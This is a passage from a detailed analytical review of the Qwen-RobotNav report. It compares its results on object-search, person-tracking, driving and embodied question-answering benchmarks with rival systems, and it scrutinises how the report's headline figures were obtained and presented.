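| Uni-LaViRA | May 2026 | 77.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | June 2026 | 75.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | 71.2 | 33.0 |
| LightNav-0 | August 2026 | 80.6 | – |
| NavProbe | September 2026 | 79.3 | 43.8 |
| StopWatch | October 2026 | 83.0 | – |

ApexNav has better sensors than RobotNav, which receives only colour images. Its camera also measures depth, and odometry tracks how far it has moved and turned. ApexNav needs no navigation training, though. It maps the boundaries between explored and unexplored space and uses an image-and-text model to score how promising each one is. If a few boundaries score well above the rest, the robot visits those. Otherwise it goes to the nearest. ApexNav also combines detections from several frames before it accepts an object as the target. Without this step, its success rate on v2 fell to 55.0%.

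The 0.6-point gap between ApexNav and RobotNav-4B is too small to rank them, because the same system's score can vary by more than that between laboratories. VLFM, an older system, scores 62.6%, 63.6% and 64.7% on v2 in the three papers. The Qwen team could have made the narrower claim that RobotNav was the best system using colour cameras alone, which ApexNav's result doesn't contradict.

The team also calls v2 the harder version, which would make its comparison with v1 scores conservative, but the evidence that v2 is harder is mixed. In the ApexNav paper, ApexNav and VLFM score 17 and 11 points higher on v2 than on v1, while SG-Nav and L3MVN score 4 and 14 points lower. The v2 buildings are larger, but the target is usually on the floor where the robot starts. On v1, more than 13% of ApexNav's searches failed because the target was on another floor. The v2 test does seem harder for Uni-NaVid.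 The Qwen team lists it at 73.7% on v1, just behind RobotNav-4B, and the StopWatch researchers measured 62.5% on v2. RobotNav's real lead over Uni-NaVid is therefore probably larger than the Qwen report suggests.

RobotNav's MP3D result has held up better against newer systems. The 4B model succeeded in 52.2% of episodes and the 8B model in 48.8%. CogNav, the best earlier system in the Qwen team's comparison, reached 46.6% using depth or odometry. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported 49.0% for LightNav-0 and 49.9% for StopWatch under the benchmark's official rules. RobotNav-4B's lead over StopWatch could be due to chance, and the simulated robots may have differed, but neither newer system clearly beats it.

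### Reaching the object without stopping

StopWatch grew out of a study of why object searches fail. The study trained a 2B version of Qwen3-VL to imitate an automatic searcher, then tested it on OVON's unseen objects. The model came within 0.25 metres of a goal position in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. When it got that close but still failed, it kept going until it ran out of steps in three-quarters of episodes and stopped in the wrong place in the rest. A second version, which also received the correct list of visible objects and the distance to the goal, succeeded in 89%.

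Imitation gives a model little practice at stopping, because each demonstration contains many movements but only one stop, always at a kind of object from the training set. A robot can explore a house for a vase much as it would for a chair, but it has to recognise the vase to stop at it.

StopWatch therefore uses two models. The first generates text from the pictures, listing the objects in view and a rough distance to the goal. The second uses this text and the pictures to choose the next movement. On the corrected test, the pair succeeded in 69.6% of episodes with unseen objects, compared with 63.6% for a model that generated no such text. A single model that did both jobs succeeded in only 50.7%, so having a navigation model describe the pictures isn't enough to improve its results.

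Better recognition would improve results further. In a test where the researchers supplied the correct distance, replacing StopWatch's own image model with GPT-6 Astra raised success from 78.6% to 81.4%. Astra found small objects much more reliably, but each step took at least nine seconds instead of one.

RobotNav probably has the same weakness, since it also learned to search by imitation and has no separate arrival signal. Its training routes may encourage it to stop too far away, because the published procedure sets no limit on the distance between the end of a route and the object named there. The Qwen team doesn't report how often RobotNav came close to the object and then failed, so the share of its failures caused by stopping errors is unknown. Liu and colleagues left RobotNav out of their comparison, along with other systems that had a different setup or no released weights.

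*ABot-N1* provides more evidence that the last few metres are difficult. It describes a test that started each unseen OVON episode where the target first comes into view, so the robot only had to recognise the object and walk up to it. ABot-N0 still succeeded in only 73.2% of these episodes, and ABot-N1 in 84.9%. Neither result can be compared with RobotNav's 53.1%, because RobotNav had to find the object first.

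#### Correct stops that count as failures

Some recorded failures result from how the benchmark labels objects. OVON counts a stop as a success only if the object's label in the scan matches the name in the command, so a robot looking for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". Other objects have the wrong label or none. The StopWatch researchers merged equivalent names and removed the 23% of unseen episodes with faulty labels. After these changes, the automatic searcher that StopWatch learned from scored 96%, up from 72% under the official rules.

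The correction raised the scores of all six systems tested on unseen objects by 5 to 16 points. It would probably raise RobotNav's 53.1% too, though it is impossible to say by how much without the model. Under the official rules, StopWatch scores 53.9%, about the same as RobotNav-4B and ABot-N0. This comparison is also rough, because the two papers report different scores for older systems. The Qwen team lists Uni-NaVid at 39.5% on this split, while the StopWatch researchers measured 32.1%.

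### Following one person

In EVT-Bench, the tracking benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced with TrackVLA, the robot must follow a simulated person from 1 to 3 metres away while facing them. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) defines the benchmark's three scores. The success rate is the share of episodes that end with the robot at the right distance and facing the person. The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the robot is tracking successfully. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end because the robot ran into the person.

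A robot can do well on one of the first two scores and badly on the other. If it follows someone for the first 90 steps of a 100-step episode and then loses them, it has a tracking rate of 90% but fails the episode. A robot that takes 20 steps to catch up and then stays in position until the end succeeds with a tracking rate of 80%.

The Qwen team tested RobotNav on the easiest part of EVT-Bench, which has 1,405 test episodes and is the part the model was trained on. The table adds later models and CoMaTrack, an earlier tracker that the team didn't include. CoMaTrack's scores come from the comparison in *ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

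| Model | Published | Cameras | Success (%) | Tracking (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA | May 2025 | One | 85.1 | 78.6 | 1.7 |
| NavFoM | September 2025 | One | 85.0 | 80.5 | – |
| ABot-N0 | February 2026 | Several | 86.9 | 87.6 | 8.5 |
| CoMaTrack | March 2026 | Several | 92.1 | 90.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | June 2026 | One | 77.4 | 90.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | One | 78.6 | 89.7 | 5.7 |
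| ReferTrack | July 2026 | One | 89.4 | 92.5 | 1.6 |
| ABot-N1 | July 2026 | Several | 90.1 | 89.8 | 4.3 |

RobotNav-4B's tracking rate of 90.0% is the best in the Qwen team's comparison, and the team calls it state of the art in the abstract of its report. CoMaTrack had reached 90.3% three months earlier, though with more cameras.

RobotNav's success rates are the lowest in the table. The 4B model is 9.5 points behind ABot-N0, far more than chance would explain. If every collision counts as a failure, 16% of RobotNav-4B's episodes failed without a collision, compared with under 5% of ABot-N0's. In those episodes the robot ended too close to the person, too far away or facing the wrong way. Together with the high tracking rate, this suggests that RobotNav often follows well for most of an episode and goes wrong late.

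#### Does training on many tasks explain it?

The Qwen team suggests that training on many tasks made RobotNav follow people more closely but left it "more conservative in declaring episode success". That explanation seems inconsistent with the definition of success, which depends on where the robot is at the end and doesn't require it to declare anything. RobotNav might sometimes stop while the person is still walking, but the team doesn't break down the failures in a way that would show this.

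The team also describes ABot-N0 and the tracker TrackVLA++ as "specifically optimised for tracking tasks". That is true of TrackVLA++, but ABot-N0 is a general navigation model like RobotNav. The team treats ABot-N0 as one in the same paragraph, where it says that RobotNav-8B has the lowest collision rate among generalist models and gives ABot-N0's rate for comparison.

Other general models don't show the supposed trade-off. NavFoM succeeded in 85.0% of episodes with one camera. *ABot-N1* tests the effect directly by comparing its general model with a version trained further on tracking alone. The general model had a higher success rate (90.1% against 87.0%), a higher tracking rate and fewer collisions. RobotNav has a different design, so its training mixture could still weaken its tracking, but training on many tasks doesn't always have this effect.

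ABot-N0's extra cameras are a better explanation for part of the gap, because a robot with side views is less likely to lose someone who turns a corner. According to Ye and colleagues, NavFoM's success rate rises from 85.0% with one camera to 88.4% with several. A similar gain would account for about a third of RobotNav's gap to ABot-N0. Extra cameras can't explain why TrackVLA, NavFoM and ReferTrack all do better than RobotNav with a single camera.

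### Picking out the right person

ReferTrack, co-written by Jiazhao Zhang, RobotNav's first-listed contributor, identifies the person to follow before it plans a path. A detector draws a numbered box around everyone in view, and the language model picks one box or reports that the target isn't there. The model then uses that choice as an extra input when planning its path. It also remembers where the earlier boxes were. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 million tracking samples, slightly fewer than RobotNav used, plus 1.3 million exercises in picking a described person out of a picture.

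This step matters most in the two harder parts of EVT-Bench. In "distracted tracking", other people are present and the command describes the target's appearance, for example "the light-skinned man in a black suit with a white belt". In "ambiguity tracking", some of the others look identical to the target, and the command may be only to follow the first person the robot sees. TrackVLA's success rate falls from 85.1% with one person to 57.6% in distracted tracking and 50.2% in ambiguity tracking. ReferTrack's rates are 73.3% and 74.1%, and ABot-N1's are 67.4% and 70.0%. ABot-N1 also runs into the person in 17.9% of episodes in both tests.

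Recognising the target is the larger problem when other people are around. Without the boxes, ReferTrack's success rate in distracted tracking dropped to 55.7%. When its developers supplied the correct box at every step, the rate rose to 81.5%, close to the 85.1% of an automatic controller that had access to everyone's position.

The Qwen team reports no scores for RobotNav on either of the harder parts, so the model's 90.0% tracking rate measures only how well it keeps up with someone who is easy to identify.

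## Driving tests on recorded and simulated roads

Qwen-RobotNav performs excellently on one driving test and poorly on another. It scores up to 91.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, where a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. In AlpaSim, where the model steers a simulated car continuously, it averages only 150 to 170 metres before leaving the road or coming dangerously close to another road user.

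### How NAVSIM scores a path

Each NAVSIM test starts from one moment of a real drive. The model receives the camera images and the car's "ego status", meaning its speed, acceleration and intended direction (left, right or straight on). It plans a path once and cannot correct it. A simulated car follows the path for four seconds while the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, without reacting to the simulated car.

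The resulting PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. *NAVSIM* defines it as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collisions) | 0 if the car hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable area compliance) | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
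| EP (ego progress) | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover |
| TTC (time to collision) | 0 if the car is ever about to hit something at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within set limits |

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* wrongly expands NC as "Navigation Compliance".

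A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. If the car also hits a static object such as a traffic cone, the score halves. If it drives into another vehicle or leaves the road, the score is 0. The benchmark averages the scores from about 12,000 scenes and reports the result out of 100. Human drivers get 94.8, losing points almost entirely because they make less progress than the rule-based planner.

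The score ignores traffic lights and stop signs, so a car can run a red light without penalty if nobody is in the way.

### The condition behind 91.4

For its headline results, the Qwen team included the car's true path over the previous three frames in the prompt. With this history, the 4B model scored 91.4 and the 8B model 90.9. Without it, both scored 79.5, 4.8 points below NavFoM. The abstract of the team's report gives the 91.4 score without mentioning that the prompt included the path history.

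Removing the history made the 4B model worse at nearly everything the score measures. It left the drivable area in 9.1% of scenes, up from 2.5%, and came too close to a collision in 11%, up from 1.5%. It also made less progress.

Supplying the history is legitimate, because it reveals nothing about the path the model has to predict and a real car can measure its own motion. NAVSIM also lets models use images from up to three earlier frames, which cover the same 1.5 seconds. But it is hard to compare RobotNav with other models, because the Qwen team doesn't say what motion information each of them received. RobotNav's 7.1-point lead over NavFoM could therefore come from the history alone.

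For some models, the inputs are known:

| Model | Motion information supplied | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network without cameras | Current speed and acceleration | 65.6 |
| TransFuser | None | 81.8 |
| TransFuser | Current speed and acceleration | 83.9 |
| UniAD | Current speed and acceleration | 83.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | No past path | 79.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | Past path | 91.4 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, before reinforcement learning | Past path and current motion | 88.2 |

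TransFuser, a much smaller model that combines camera images with laser measurements of distance, loses only about 2 points without the car's speed and acceleration, while RobotNav loses 12 without the car's past path. RobotNav therefore seems to depend far more on information about the car's motion, although the two experiments removed different inputs and the Qwen team doesn't say whether RobotNav still received the current speed.

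### Why the last 1.5 seconds help so much

A car can't change its speed or direction instantly, so its recent movement largely determines where it can be a few seconds later. Suppose it covered 5 metres, then 4.5, then 4, each in half a second. It is braking at 2 metres per second squared and now travels at 7.5 metres per second. If it keeps braking, it will stop after about 14 metres, whereas at a steady speed it would cover 30 metres in the next four seconds. A model can easily calculate the car's speed and braking from past positions, but estimating them from a few pictures taken half a second apart is much harder.

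The history also contains clues to the human driver's decisions. If the driver has already started braking for a queue or turning into a side street, the model being tested only has to continue the manoeuvre, without making the decision itself.

Researchers had already found this problem on nuScenes, an older driving dataset, where the usual test measures how far a planned path deviates from the human driver's. A small network called AD-MLP achieved state-of-the-art results there using only the car's past path and ego status, with no information about the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed that ego status dominates such scores. It argued that a safety-critical system shouldn't rely on ego status alone, and attributed the problem partly to the dataset's imbalance. According to *NAVSIM*, about three-quarters of nuScenes scenes involve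 little more than driving straight ahead.

The NAVSIM developers therefore removed the easy scenes. A car that kept its speed and heading scored 79 on their unfiltered recordings, but scores only 20.6 on the final test. The network without cameras scores 65.6, still far below models with cameras.

This makes it unlikely that RobotNav reached 91.4 while ignoring its cameras. However, the network without cameras received only the current motion, and a past path might have helped it. Testing RobotNav with the history and no images would have shown how much the cameras contribute, but the Qwen team didn't do this.

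### A narrow lead on NAVSIM

RobotNav-4B's score is the highest in the Qwen team's comparison, but only 0.3 points above ReflectDrive and 0.6 above ReCogDrive. Three training runs of TransFuser with identical settings scored between 83.3 and 84.4, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, had also scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard two years before RobotNav. The Qwen team's comparison includes only a later version, Hydra-MDP++, which scored 86.6.

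The results for the Qwen team's later driving model, reported in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), don't exceed RobotNav's. The best version of Qwen-Drive scores 90.7 with a single path per scene. It reaches 91.4 only when the evaluators generate six paths and keep the one with the highest PDM score, which a real car couldn't do because the score depends on what happens next. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* claims the highest score among the methods it compares, which don't include RobotNav.

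The paper also warns against treating the PDM score as a direct measure of interactive driving. It says further gains near the top of the scale may increasingly reflect adaptation to the scoring rules.

### AlpaSim keeps the car moving

The RobotNav report calls its NAVSIM scores "closed-loop metrics", but in a closed-loop test the model's movements change what it sees next, and in NAVSIM they don't. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, notes that NAVSIM misses the errors that build up over longer drives, and adds three benchmarks from the driving simulator CARLA.

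The Qwen team used AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, for its closed-loop test. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that AlpaSim reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions, so it can generate camera images from places where the original car never went. The model plans a path, a controller steers the car along it, and the model plans again from the new images. The surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, as in NAVSIM, so AlpaSim doesn't test how other drivers would respond to the car.

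The simulator records when the car leaves the road or has a close encounter with another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between these events. The version below counts only close encounters for which the tested car is responsible. The 920-scenario results come from the RobotNav report and the 916-scenario results from *Qwen-Drive-1.0*.

| Model | Scenarios | At-fault close encounters (%) | Off-road (%) | AlpaSim score |
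|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 920 | 22 | 34 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 920 | 22 | 27 | 0.17 |
| Alpamayo-R1-0.5B | 920 | 9 | 19 | 0.35 |
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | 920 | 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | 916 | 6 | 17 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, before reinforcement learning | 916 | 12 | 24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, after reinforcement learning | 916 | 11 | 12 | 0.37 |

In NVIDIA's own test, each scenario lasted up to 20 seconds and ended at the first event. If the Qwen team used the same rule, RobotNav-4B failed in 56% of its scenarios, RobotNav-8B in 49% and Alpamayo-R1-10B in 20%.

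The larger RobotNav stays on the road more reliably. The 7-point difference in off-road rates, measured over 920 scenarios, is more than three times its standard error. But size can't explain why RobotNav scores lower than Alpamayo-R1, whose smallest version gets more than twice RobotNav-4B's score with an eighth of its parameters.

The score can also mislead. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes a model, DriveWAM, that often stood still and completed only 35% of its routes, yet scored 0.53 because a stationary car rarely causes an incident. The Qwen team gives no progress figures for RobotNav, so the results don't show whether it drove too cautiously or too fast.

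### Why the results differ

RobotNav was trained on millions of samples from OpenScene, the source of NAVSIM's scenes, but not on AlpaSim or its recordings, so the Qwen team calls the AlpaSim test zero-shot. Alpamayo-R1's training data came from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving across more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, compared with 120 hours in OpenScene.

In NAVSIM, the supplied history always comes from a competent human driver, so the last 1.5 seconds are a good guide to the next four. The Qwen team doesn't say whether RobotNav received a past path in AlpaSim. If it did, that path would have been a less reliable guide, because it would increasingly have reflected RobotNav's own driving, including its mistakes. For example, the past path of a car drifting towards the kerb would suggest drifting further.

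Small errors can also grow in AlpaSim. NAVSIM may give a full score to a path that is 20 centimetres off after four seconds, but in AlpaSim the next plan starts from that wrong position, with camera images that are rare in human driving. RobotNav learned to drive by imitating recorded human paths, so it had little practice at returning to its lane.

The NAVSIM developers ran 151 planners on 396 scenes to test how well their score predicts closed-loop driving. The score predicted closed-loop results better than older measures of distance from the human path did. It agreed more closely with 4-second closed-loop drives than with 15-second ones, possibly because some failures take time to develop.

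RobotNav may also react slowly, because the images in its main driving data are half a second apart. Qwen-Drive's input has the same spacing, and its developers suspect that this slows its reactions in AlpaSim, where a car replans at short intervals. They contrast Qwen-Drive with Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, which uses closely spaced images from the last 0.4 seconds.

The NAVSIM result gives limited support to the idea that one model can serve both robots and cars. The same weights that guide a robot to the fridge can continue a human driver's manoeuvre on familiar kinds of road. In AlpaSim, however, RobotNav couldn't reliably drive safely for even 20 seconds. This doesn't rule out a shared model, because RobotNav had much less driving data than Alpamayo-R1. A fairer test would train RobotNav on a comparable amount.

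### A separate Qwen model for cars

The Qwen team developed Qwen-Drive-1.0 with Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The model starts from a newer vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and adds a planning network with about 1.1 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as RobotNav's action head. The planning network uses flow matching to produce 50 waypoints over five seconds. Another added component detects objects and maps the surroundings in three dimensions.

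Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive scores 3.2 points lower than RobotNav-4B on NAVSIM but almost twice as high in AlpaSim. Qwen-Drive's training data probably explains part of its lead in AlpaSim, because nearly half of its planning samples come from the same collection of recordings as the AlpaSim scenarios. An easier test is unlikely to explain the lead, since Alpamayo-R1-10B did worse in the Qwen-Drive experiments than in the RobotNav ones.

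Reinforcement learning then rewarded Qwen-Drive partly for a high PDM score on NAVSIM training scenes. Its NAVSIM score rose from 88.2 to 90.7, and its off-road rate in AlpaSim halved. The car also became more cautious, completing 48% of its routes on average instead of 54%. Qwen-Drive still scored well below Alpamayo-R1-10B.

Outsiders can check these results. According to TechNode, the release includes the code and the weights, with versions of the planning network from before and after reinforcement learning, all under the Apache 2.0 licence.

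## Tests of the model as a tool of a larger planner

A robot sent to find a mug may have to search the kitchen, record that the mug wasn't there, and try the corridor next. The planner, a general model called Qwen3.6-Plus, keeps that record and decides what to do next. RobotNav only carries out the planner's individual commands.

### Searching for a mug

According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, each call from the planner contains a plain-language sub-goal, a task mode and a set of observation settings. These settings control how RobotNav divides its visual tokens among past and present images. The planner normally adjusts only the token budget, the temporal decay and the choice of moments, and leaves the camera weights and per-image limits at the robot's defaults.

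In the Qwen team's example, the planner first sends RobotNav to search the kitchen area in object-finding mode. The robot has to keep track of where it has looked, so the planner sets a large token budget, a weak preference for recent pictures, and sampling from the whole route. The team gives no numbers, but at the ends of the training ranges these settings would be 4,096 tokens, a $\gamma$ of 1 and "random" sampling.

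The software that connects the two models sends the planner a short record of the walk, because returning every picture would soon fill the planner's input. In the example, the robot entered the kitchen, checked the countertop and the dining table, and saw a sink but no mug. The record gives the outcome as "target not found" and lists the numbers of two key images, which the planner can call up later. Lasting conclusions go into a notebook. One entry marks the kitchen as done and lists a corridor shelf, visible in an earlier image, as still worth checking.

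The planner can now look at that image again and send the robot to the shelf. Once a likely mug is in view, the planner switches to tracking or going to a point. Old pictures matter much less at this stage, so it uses a smaller token budget, a stronger preference for recent pictures and only the latest moments. At the other ends of their ranges, the budget is 2,048 tokens and $\gamma$ is 3.

The benchmark tests seem to have used a simpler arrangement. *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail under the name NavMCP. Its three lead authors all worked on RobotNav, and it reports the same planner and navigator, with identical headline scores. The paper lists every tool the planner could use. The two main navigation tools, for finding objects and following instructions,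 accept a sub-goal, a step limit and constraints such as a preferred region. No tool changes the token budget, the temporal decay or the choice of moments. The question-answering scores therefore probably don't test the adjustable memory that the Qwen team presents as RobotNav's main advance.

According to the paper, the software creates these records by first saving a front view every four steps during a walk, keeping at most 16 per call. A vision-language model then describes the rooms, objects and exits in these views and links each one to its source image. The notebook holds up to 100 entries. The planner may answer that an object is absent only if the robot has covered the relevant area, since not seeing a mug in one view is weak evidence that it isn't there.

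### Questions that require a walk

In embodied question answering, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and explores until it can answer a question about the building. *GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How many chairs are there at the dining table?" The robot can guess that the table is near the kitchen, but it still has to find the table, count the chairs and decide when it has seen enough.

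The Qwen team used three benchmarks, all set in scanned HM3D buildings:

- HM-EQA has 500 multiple-choice questions in 267 buildings.
- MT-HM3D has 1,587 questions that involve several objects, often in different rooms, such as whether the kitchen table is bigger than the one in the study. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer*, had GPT-4o write the questions from pictures of each building, then filtered and checked them.
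- EXPRESS-Bench has 2,044 questions with free-form answers, which a language model grades from 0 to 100. A second score, $E_{\text{path}}$, multiplies the grade by the length of a sufficient reference path as a share of the distance the robot travelled.

The Qwen team labels the second benchmark "MT-EQA" in its results table, but that is the name of an older dataset, introduced in *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) and set in artificial houses. The text of the report uses both names.

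FAST-EQA (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) was the strongest earlier system on HM-EQA and EXPRESS-Bench. It first uses a language model to predict which rooms are relevant to the question. For "Where did I leave my blanket?", these might be the bedroom and the living room. The robot gives priority to doorways and narrow openings, since these usually lead to a different kind of room, and keeps a fixed number of relevant pictures for each object in the question. Saxena and colleagues' Graph-EQA instead builds a map of rooms and objects as it explores. Zhai and colleagues' Memory-EQA stores descriptions and locations of what it has seen.

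| System | Language model | HM-EQA (%) | Steps | MT-HM3D (%) | Steps | EXPRESS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-EQA | GPT-4o; Qwen2-VL-7B on MT-HM3D | 63.5 | 0.20 | 45.6 | 0.45 | – |
| Memory-EQA | Probably GPT-4o | 61.4 | 0.40 | 43.1 | 0.41 | – |
| FAST-EQA | GPT-4o and Prismatic-7B | 69.2 | 0.65 | 50.5 | 0.52 | 68.7 |
| RobotNav-8B | Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.1 | 0.17 | 52.1 | 0.22 | 77.66 |
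| RobotNav-8B | Qwen3.6-Plus | 76.7 | 0.15 | 54.4 | 0.19 | 79.27 |

The lead on HM-EQA is 7.5 points. With 500 questions, the difference between two systems has a standard error of at most about 2.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

RobotNav's record of 54.4% on MT-HM3D is doubtful. Zhai and colleagues originally reported 55.1% for Memory-EQA, and the FAST-EQA paper repeats that figure. The Qwen team lists 43.1% for Memory-EQA and cites an unrelated paper about allocating power among several robots as its source. Lei and colleagues also list 43.1% and say they used each rival's latest result, so Zhai and colleagues may have revised their score. If the original figure stands, the two systems score about the same.

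### Three percentages in the abstract

The abstract of the Qwen team's report claims improvements of 10.8% on HM-EQA and 15.4% on EXPRESS-Bench. These are relative gains. The HM-EQA score is 7.5 points above FAST-EQA's 69.2, and the EXPRESS-Bench score rose by 10.57 points from 68.7.

The abstract also claims "77% fewer navigation steps". That figure compares the system's step count of 0.15 on HM-EQA with FAST-EQA's 0.65, the highest in the comparison. FAST-EQA's developers deliberately favoured accuracy over short searches. The reduction is 25% when compared with Graph-EQA's 0.20.

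These steps are not footsteps or metres. Lei and colleagues give the formula:

$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{N}\left(H + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ \left\lceil\frac{L_k}{3}\right\rceil - 1\right)\right)$$

$H$ is the number of times the software calls the planner, $K$ is the number of walks, and $L_k$ is the length of walk $k$ in metres. $N$ is the step allowance for the building, which is three times the square root of its floor area in square metres, rounded down. A 100-square-metre home has an allowance of 30 steps. If the software calls the planner six times and the robot makes walks of 8 m and 2.5 m, the 8 m walk adds two steps and the 2.5 m walk adds none. The total is 8 steps out of 30, or 0.27.

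The formula for RobotNav adds steps for long walks because RobotNav can cross a house on one instruction, while the older systems move at most 3 metres per decision. Even so, the counts aren't fully comparable. FAST-EQA counts turns on the spot as steps. Apart from the allowance for distance, the RobotNav formula counts only how often the system calls its planner, which Lei and colleagues say accounts for most of the running time. It leaves out the navigator's own computations and the work of the models that detect objects and write the records.

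The EXPRESS-Bench results suggest that RobotNav's routes were no more direct than FAST-EQA's. RobotNav's $E_{\text{path}}$ is 33.96 and FAST-EQA's is 29.25, a gain that the Qwen team presents as evidence of more targeted exploration. But $E_{\text{path}}$ also rises when the answers improve. Dividing it by the answer score gives an average path efficiency in which better answers count for more. This average is 0.43 for both systems, so nearly all of the gain comes from better answers.

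### Planner or navigator?

RobotNav's planner is much newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so some of the lead over older systems could come from the planner alone. In the Qwen team's tests, replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus while keeping the same navigator added 2.6 points on HM-EQA, 2.3 on MT-HM3D and 1.6 on EXPRESS-Bench, which gives a hint of the size of this effect. The team did not report a test that kept the planner and changed the navigator.

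In August 2026, Lei and colleagues compared systems using the same planner, an open model called Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. RobotNav-8B scored 74.0% on HM-EQA, compared with 63.5% for their reproduction of FAST-EQA and 57.6% for an older system, Explore-EQA. However, FAST-EQA had scored 69.2% in its developers' own tests with GPT-4o. Either the reproduction is weaker than the original or FAST-EQA's prompts suit GPT-4o better, so the 10.5-point lead may overstate RobotNav's advantage. Its lead over FAST-EQA's published score is 4.8 points.

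The authors then changed one part of their own system at a time:

| Navigator | Change to the connecting software | HM-EQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RobotNav-8B | None | 74.0 |
| RobotNav-4B | None | 73.3 |
| StreamVLN | None | 69.3 |
| Fixed rule that heads for unexplored areas | None | 65.3 |
| Random walk | None | 60.9 |
| RobotNav-8B | Only one task mode | 72.0 |
| RobotNav-8B | No notebook or list of open questions | 69.4 |
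| RobotNav-8B | Only the final view and status returned | 68.1 |
| RobotNav-8B | Plain tool call without any of these features | 59.1 |

RobotNav-8B scores 8.7 points more than the fixed rule and 4.7 more than StreamVLN, so a good navigator clearly helps. Its lead over StreamVLN is much smaller here than on R2R, where it leads by 15 points with four cameras. One likely reason is that a planner can read the record of a failed walk and send the robot out again.

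The software connecting the planner to RobotNav matters at least as much as the navigation model itself. RobotNav-8B with a plain tool call does no better than random walking with the full software. With the plain call, the planner receives only the last view from each trip, so it gets no information about a mug that the robot passed on the way. It also has no notebook to stop it searching the same room twice. Switching between task modes seems less important. Limiting the planner to one mode lowers the score by 2 points, or ten questions, which could be chance.

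Some of the 74.0% requires no navigation, since a model that saw only the robot's first view answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, partly by guessing among the options.

The system is weakest at counting. With Qwen3.6-Plus as the planner, it answered 65.0% of counting questions correctly, compared with 80.6% of questions about whether something is there. The planner sometimes counts the same dining chair twice when several saved images show it from different angles.

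The tests also provide little evidence about a robot that works in one home all day, because Lei and colleagues emptied the notebook before every question, as is usual. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) examines robots that answer several questions in the same building and keep their memory in between. It finds that keeping the memory isn't enough, because flat maps of the free floor lose what the robot saw, and models trained on short histories perform poorly on long ones.

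#### Six questions for a robot dog

Lei and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. This test was separate from the errand to look for an umbrella at a coffee shop. Qwen3.6-Plus was the planner throughout. Each system made 60 attempts, and people judged the answers.

| System | One room (%) | Several rooms (%) | Over 20 m (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
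| RobotNav, full software | 90 | 85 | 60 | 78.3 |
| Fixed exploration rule, full software | 70 | 60 | 15 | 48.3 |
| RobotNav, no multi-step planning or notebook | 80 | 35 | 0 | 38.3 |

The advantage of combining RobotNav with the full software grows with distance, which fits the simulator results. But the 60 attempts cover only six questions, two at each distance, each tried five times from each of two starting points. One of the long-distance questions was how many lifts a particular hall had. The large gaps probably reflect a real difference in these places, but two questions are too few to estimate how often the system would succeed on long searches in general.

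### A general model that picks its own route

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tried NavProbe, a system without a trained navigator. GPT-5.5 does the reasoning in two roles. In one, it keeps a list of sub-goals and looks up earlier pictures when something is unclear, such as whether the robot turned before or after the landmark in the instruction. In the other, it picks the next destination from labelled points in the current picture. Conventional software generates these points from depth images and a map, and a shortest-path program in the simulator moves the robot to the chosen one.

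NavProbe succeeded on 71.7% of R2R routes, almost the same as RobotNav-8B's 72.1% with four cameras. The test had only 100 episodes, run three times, so the standard error is about 4.5 points. On RxR, NavProbe reached 55.3%, far below RobotNav-8B's 76.5%. It also strayed further from the described routes, with an nDTW of 53.9 out of 100 against 72.5. NavProbe had depth images and the simulator's path program, which RobotNav lacked, so the similar R2R scores don't show that the two steer equally well.

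A stronger language model doesn't by itself explain NavProbe's result. When Liu and colleagues ran the older Uni-LaViRA with GPT-5.5, it scored 61.7%, only a point above its published result. Memory made a larger difference. NavProbe fell to 57.3% when it could neither look up old evidence nor save conclusions from it. Giving GPT-5.5 the full history at every decision also lowered the score, to 62.0%. These results support Alibaba's choice to give the planner short records and let it request old images.

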